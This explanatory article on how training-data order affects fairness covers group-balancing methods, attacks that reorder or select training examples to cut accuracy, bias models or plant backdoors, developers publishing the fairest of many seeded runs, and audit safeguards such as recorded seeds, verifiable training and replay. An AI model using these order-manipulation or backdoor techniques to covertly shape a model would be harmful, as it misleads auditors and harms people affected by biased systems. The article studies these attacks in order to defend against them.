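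Wu and colleagues did not measure accuracy for each group, and easy-first order might well harm minority groups. Fazla and Hashemi found that difficulty scores depend mostly on the spurious feature, so the exceptions tend to be scored as hardest. In the invented dataset of 1,000 birds, the easiest 900 could then contain no exceptions, and the background would agree with every label in the early data, which is the opposite of a balanced warm-up. Hard-first order would place the exceptions early, but also any mislabelled birds.

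The order in which examples are presented can change the order in which a network learns them, but it doesn't always. Wu and colleagues found that similar networks learn images in a similar order when the training data is randomly shuffled. Training on easy images first left this order largely unchanged, while training on hard images first made networks learn difficult images earlier.

### The labels each method needs

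Group labels can be expensive, and the methods differ in how many they use:

| Method | When the mix changes | Labels on training data | Labels on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Data Expansion | Balanced at the start | Every example's group | Groups, to choose the checkpoint |
| GroupDRO | Adjusted throughout | Every example's group | Groups, for tuning |
| Last-layer retraining | Balanced at the end | Classes only | Groups, for retraining and tuning |
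| Automatic feature reweighting | Roughly balanced at the end | Classes only | Classes for retraining, usually groups for tuning |
| Late reweighting, as tested | Class weights at the end | Classes only | Classes only |
| FairBatch | Adjusted after each epoch | Classes and every person's population | None beyond the training set |

Progressive Data Expansion used only about 274 Waterbirds images before its best checkpoint, but finding the 56 waterbirds on land still requires group labels for the full training set. Last-layer retraining needs group labels only for the smaller validation set. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all competing methods already use these labels for tuning, so developers may as well train on them too.

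More recent methods try to infer the groups. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) starts from the frozen image features of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and text. It trains a deliberately biased classifier, treats that classifier's errors as signs of group membership, and then trains a linear classifier with outputs adjusted for the size of each inferred group. Like memorisation-aware training, it corrects the imbalance through the loss and needs no special order. Fazla and Hashemi select their small subset by difficulty, without group labels, and intend it to represent all groups equally. It could therefore also serve as a balanced warm-up, although they did not test this.

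### Why both ends can work

On Waterbirds, Progressive Data Expansion resembles last-layer retraining because in both, the last data to change the weights much were balanced. At Progressive Data Expansion's best checkpoint, at least 80% of the images in use still came from the balanced warm-up. The learning rate was also a hundred times lower in the expansion stage, so its sum over all the expansion steps was about 0.3% of the warm-up's. In experiments by Hill and colleagues, unbalanced data at the end of training undid the benefit of a balanced start. The Waterbirds results do not conflict with this, because the unbalanced data in Progressive Data Expansion had much less opportunity to change the weights.

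Both approaches also start from pretrained networks, which don't have to learn the bird features from scratch. Balanced training can then succeed early, by favouring these features from the start, or late, by changing their weights in the last layer. The synthetic network started without such features, and the theorem predicts that standard training will barely learn the core feature in the period it covers, so a new last layer would have little information about that feature to use.

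This suggests that a balanced start should work better when standard training suppresses the core feature, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model, provided there are enough minority examples to learn it from. If there are too few minority examples for a network to learn good features from, a balanced end should do better, because the network can first learn those features from all the data. On CivilComments, for example, training on the balanced subset alone gave 64.7%, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points across runs, while last-layer retraining gave 70.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.8. No study here has compared the two approaches on a task where standard training fails to learn the core feature.

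## Ordering as a means of manipulation, and how it can be checked

Someone who inspects a training dataset for bias can count the examples in each group, check the labels and look for altered images. These checks would not reveal a manipulated order, because the dataset contains the same examples in any order. LeDoux argues that no audit of content can detect this manipulation, and sees a particular risk where one AI model influences the training of another. A person who controls the data pipeline (the software and hardware that deliver examples to the model) could change the trained model without altering the dataset.

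### Attacks that change only the order

Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on two sets of photographs and on AGNews, a set of news articles sorted by topic. In some attacks they rearranged whole batches without changing their contents, and in others they moved individual examples between batches. The ranges below cover four ways of choosing the order:

| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
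|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Whole batches rearranged | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Whole batches rearranged, data drawn afresh every epoch | 89.4–90.3% | 72.4–74.9% | 90.1–91.0% |
| Individual examples moved | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |

Rearranging whole batches cut accuracy by about 11 to 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 22 to 24 on CIFAR-100, but left accuracy on the text task almost unchanged. Moving individual examples was far more damaging. The image networks in the last row reached their best accuracy in the first epoch, before the attack began, and their accuracy then fell to roughly the level of guessing.

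Order may explain less of the whole-batch results than it appears to. In the second row, the attacker collected the data during the first epoch and reused it in every later one. When the data was drawn afresh every epoch, accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100. Repeating the same batches may therefore have caused much of the damage to accuracy. If the pipeline normally crops and flips images at random, reusing the data would also have repeated the same crops and flips, making the images easier to memorise. Training accuracy on CIFAR-10 was indeed over 99% under attack, compared with 95.5% without it.

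A brief attack could also have a lasting effect. Manipulating the data order only during epoch 10 left a CIFAR-10 network about 3 percentage points less accurate at epoch 100.

Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors, which make a network give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contains a particular pattern. They did this by controlling which genuine images the network trained on, without altering any of them. When the attacker had full access to the network, the best backdoor worked on 91% of test images on average. Without access, the best figure was 68%. These attacks repeat some examples and leave out others, so counting how often the network trained on each example could expose them, though it would not expose an attack that only changes their order.

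None of these experiments measured bias. Shumailov and colleagues listed fairness as future work, and Ganesh and colleagues later used a data order called AdvOrder to widen the gap between men and women. Schneier (2022), in *Manipulating Machine-Learning Systems through the Order of the Training Data*, quotes a hypothetical example from the attack's inventors, in which a company that wants a secretly sexist credit-scoring system collects representative data but starts training on a few people chosen to give the wrong impression. A handful of early examples would probably have little lasting effect in batch learning, since the experiments that found primacy effects usually changed the data for many epochs.

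A newer experiment also suggests that manipulating only the start of training has a limited effect. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) put a chosen sequence of existing examples at the start of training. All four orders it tested lowered accuracy after five epochs, but the network kept learning, and the paper calls the effect modest. Adding 200 new samples could lower accuracy by 10 points over the same period, even when the training program shuffled everything. An attacker who can change the dataset may therefore have little reason to reorder it, unless someone will inspect the data.

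### Access and detection

An attacker could interfere with the order in the operating system, the disk, the storage network, or the software that samples the data or loads it in advance. Shumailov and colleagues point out that different parties may control these components when a model is large. Their attacks did not require access to the model. An attack like AdvOrder needs more information, because the attacker must know each person's group and label. The developer who trains the model already has this information and is therefore best placed to manipulate the order.

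An attacker could also manipulate the order through the random number generator. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) examines how popular machine-learning software chooses its seeds. Keras uses the fixed text "global_seed" by default, and PyTorch uses the computer's clock on 32-bit Windows systems. Anyone who knows the seed can work out the order of the batches. But to change the order, an attacker would have to replace the seed or the generator, for instance by tampering with a software library that the developer downloads.

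Ordinary monitoring would catch some of these attacks but not others. Training accuracy rose in the CIFAR-10 attacks, so tracking it would not expose them. The 11-point fall in test accuracy would alarm a developer who knew what to expect on CIFAR-10, but on a new dataset the developer might blame the difficulty of the task. AdvOrder preserved overall accuracy, so only checking accuracy for each group would reveal it. Choosing the run with the best ordinary score doesn't help either. Of six speech recognition runs by Ginjala and colleagues, the one with the fewest errors on familiar recordings had the most on Common Voice, a more varied collection.

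All the evidence that manipulated orders do harm comes from experiments. None of the studies discussed here documents a real case, but that is only weak evidence that there hasn't been one, because a manipulated order would be hard to discover afterwards if nobody had recorded the order used. Prabhu and colleagues note that attackers have exploited seeds taken from the clock to break encryption.

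### Publishing the fairest of many runs

Even without designing an order or intending to deceive, a developer can get a misleading result by training many times with different seeds and publishing the run that passes a fairness test. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, call this discrimination hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers repeat analyses until one looks significant.

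Suppose a classifier's true positive rate is 6 percentage points lower for women than for men in every run, and the developer wants a gap below 4 points. The test set contains 200 women who belong in the positive class. As in the earlier example of test noise, a fifth of them are borderline cases that each run gets right or wrong at random. If the men's rate is stable, the measured gap then has a standard deviation of 1.6 points across runs:

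| Runs tried | Smallest measured gap, on average | Chance that at least one run passes | Gap on new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 points | 10% | 6.0 points |
| 10 | 3.6 points | 66% | 6.0 points |
| 50 | 2.4 points | 99.6% | 6.0 points |

In practice the true gap also varies between runs, so part of the improvement may be real. If both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution, the real part is on average

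real improvement = apparent improvement × true variance ÷ (true variance + noise variance)

If the true gap has a standard deviation of 1 point, the noise variance is 2.5 and only 29% of the improvement is real. The best of 50 runs then has a measured gap of about 1.8 points and a true gap of about 4.8. With 5,000 women in the test set instead of 200, the measured gap would be about 3.6 points and the true gap about 3.9.

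Black, Gillis and Hall compared four kinds of classifier, all trained to give positive answers to men and women at equal rates. On mortgage records from Boston, logistic regression was the least fair on average over ten random splits into training and test data, with a gap of 20.1 points, compared with 9.0 to 10.6 for the others. On one split, however, its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. Someone who reported only that split could present the least fair method as the fairest. Selective reporting of seeds could mislead in the same way. In *Your fairness may vary* (2021), changing only the seed of a language model that detects toxic comments moved its gap in equalized odds between 0.11 and 0.30, while its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, stayed between 0.79 and 0.80.

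Choosing among runs can also be a legitimate way to reduce bias. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that because many models can be about equally accurate, a developer who makes some effort can almost certainly find one that discriminates less. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) supports this with models trained on small samples and tested on the whole population, which removes test noise. For many datasets and methods, the gap in selection rates varied much more than accuracy did. These models differed in their training samples, so the results don't show how much reshuffling alone could reduce bias.

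A legitimate search and discrimination hacking can involve the same training runs. They differ in whether the developer discloses the search and measures the chosen model's gap on people whose data was not used to choose it.

A developer can also make a classifier look fair by choosing how to test it. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes reporting only the favourable measures of fairness, or adding and removing attributes until a measure looks good. As a safeguard, *One Model Many Scores* (2023) proposes multiverse analysis, in which the developer reports how much the results vary across many reasonable choices of design and evaluation.

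### Recording the order

The easiest safeguard is to save the seed, the name and version of the random-number generator, and the shuffling code. A developer could also save the order itself. For the census networks of Ganesh and colleagues, with 137,000 records and 300 epochs, this would take about 160 megabytes at four bytes per record per epoch.

An auditor could then regenerate the shuffle from the seed and compare it with the saved order. With group labels, the auditor could also check whether each group is spread evenly through the epoch. In the invented example of AdvOrder, low-earning women make up 30% of the dataset but are absent from the first 4,000 records, which would almost never happen in a random shuffle.

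The recorded order may not be the one used in training, and someone may have chosen it even if it looks random. Prabhu and colleagues found that none of the machine-learning software they studied puts its random number generators through a full set of statistical tests of randomness. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes a tampered generator that was very hard to detect with the standard tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at their default settings. Testing the generator also cannot reveal that a developer picked one seed out of a thousand, because the generator itself works correctly.

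### Randomness with a known origin

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose calculating the seed from the dataset with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any input into a short, unpredictable code. Changing one bit of one example gives an unrelated order, so a developer can't design an order and then find a seed that produces it.

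A developer can still choose between random orders, because the formula for the seed includes a 32-bit number that the developer picks. This number lets honest developers run several experiments, but it alone allows about 4.3 billion seeds. The seed also depends on how the dataset is listed, so listing the same examples differently would give even more. Trying many seeds takes a lot of computation if each requires a full training run, but little if the developer only needs to retrain a small classifier for one more epoch.

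To stop the developer from steering the choice of batches, *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes drawing them with verifiable random functions, whose outputs come with a proof that the developer calculated them correctly. To also stop the developer from choosing among several runs, someone else would have to supply a random number after the developer had committed to the dataset, and the developer would have to account for every run started with that number.

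### Replaying the training

An auditor can check that training followed the declared order by repeating part of it from a saved checkpoint and comparing the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. Replaying randomly chosen parts will often miss a brief manipulation. If someone manipulates only one of 300 epochs, an auditor who replays 30 at random has a 10% chance of including it. The auditor should always include the end of training, because recent batches can have so much influence. Replaying only the last epoch takes a three-hundredth of the compute of the full run.

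Choi and colleagues also offer a less compute-intensive test, based on memorisation. Language models fit examples unusually well just after seeing them, so an auditor can check whether each checkpoint fits the data that supposedly came just before it. With 1% of the data, their new tests took 1.3% as much computation as training. But the test for the declared order shows only whether an example came in the right segment between two checkpoints, not its position within that segment. With two checkpoints per epoch, a segment of the census training would be 535 batches long, and a shared sequence of at most 200 batches was enough to bring the networks' fairness gaps closer together.

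Replaying training exactly is difficult because different graphics processors round numbers differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) solve this in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* by training with extra precision and recording how the trainer rounded certain results. An auditor who copies that rounding gets identical weights on another type of processor. If the weights differ, the two parties can compare their saved codes to find the first checkpoint that doesn't match.

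The method made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the auditor had to repeat the whole run. For an image network with 23 million weights, the rounding records took up about 91 megabytes per step, or roughly 7 terabytes for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10. Srivastava and colleagues also found that models trained in different orders differed much more than models trained on different processors. A client who accepts any random order therefore leaves the trainer a lot of freedom to influence the model, even if the auditor can replay the run exactly. To remove that freedom, the client has to specify the order in advance.

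*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives the same stretch of training to several cloud companies and looks for results that stand out. When half the companies planted backdoors, the method identified 99.6% of them. The researchers did not test it on manipulated orders, which might be harder to spot because honest runs also give different results when their data orders differ.

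Cryptographic proofs can remove the need to trust an auditor. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that keeps the data secret and fails if the trainer skips or reorders updates. Computing time has been a major obstacle. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to train on one batch of 16 images, compared with 6 seconds for their own method.

A more recent system adds much less overhead. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the training program write a signed record of every update, including a code for its batch, and replay a random selection of updates. For a language model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The practical version is secure only if the trainer cannot tamper with the program that signs the records. A valid record also does not reveal other runs that the developer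 discarded.

### Reporting several runs on fresh data

An auditor can detect a selected run or a manipulated order by retraining with new seeds, even without a record of the original training. Suppose the auditor trains 20 new models and measures their gaps and the published model's gap on the same new people. If the published model came from an ordinary run, its gap would be the smallest of the 21 only about 5% of the time. A legitimate search would also produce an unusually small gap, so such a gap is not proof of wrongdoing. An unusually large gap might point to something like AdvOrder. If the published gap was small but the model's gap on the new people is typical, the original result was probably luck.

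The number of runs needed depends on the system. Ginjala and colleagues calculate that the ethnicity gaps of two speech recognisers, each trained once, must differ by more than 0.30 (as a share of the overall error rate) to exceed what seeds alone would produce. Detecting a true difference of 0.5 in the ratio of the highest to the lowest error rate would take five seeds per system for ethnicity and 94 for accent. These figures are rough because they estimated the spread from only six runs.

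| Safeguard | Can reveal | Can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded seed and order | An order that doesn't match the seed | A false record, or a seed chosen from many | Very low |
| Seed calculated from the dataset | An order designed in advance | An order chosen from many random ones | Very low |
| Replay of selected parts | Undeclared changes in those parts | Changes elsewhere | In proportion to the parts replayed |
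| Full exact replay | Any undeclared change | A harmful order the client accepted | Slower training, plus a second full run |
| Signed record with random replays | Undeclared updates, with high probability | Discarded runs | Up to 19% more time in Liu and Sharma's test |
| Several runs on fresh data | Lucky or unusual models | Bias that all the runs share | Several more runs and new test data |

### What rules ask for

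A legal duty to examine datasets for bias would not by itself expose a manipulated order or a selected seed. Black, Gillis and Hall reviewed US policy as it stood in 2024 and found that it paid little attention to whether fairness results are robust. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights called for continued testing for disparities after a system is in use. Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, called for repeatable evaluations. NIST's voluntary risk framework warns that measurements can be gamed. The provisions described in the review cover testing and monitoring, but do not ask developers to record how they shuffled the data, justify their choice of seed or let anyone replay the training.

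US discrimination law has long demanded solid statistics mainly from people who bring claims. Courts often expect them to show that a disparity is too large to be due to chance. Black, Gillis and Hall argue that a company claiming its model is fair should face comparable scrutiny. They recommend confidence intervals for fairness results, a record of every analysis and a testing plan registered in advance. They also suggest that regulators test models on populations the developer hasn't seen, and change those populations regularly so that developers can't gradually tune their models to them.

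Other proposals would encourage developers to train more models. Black, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that a company defending a model with discriminatory effects should have to show that it first made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory one. Companies would then routinely choose between training runs, and could be rewarded for lucky results unless the law also required them to disclose how many models they tried and to test the chosen one on fresh data.
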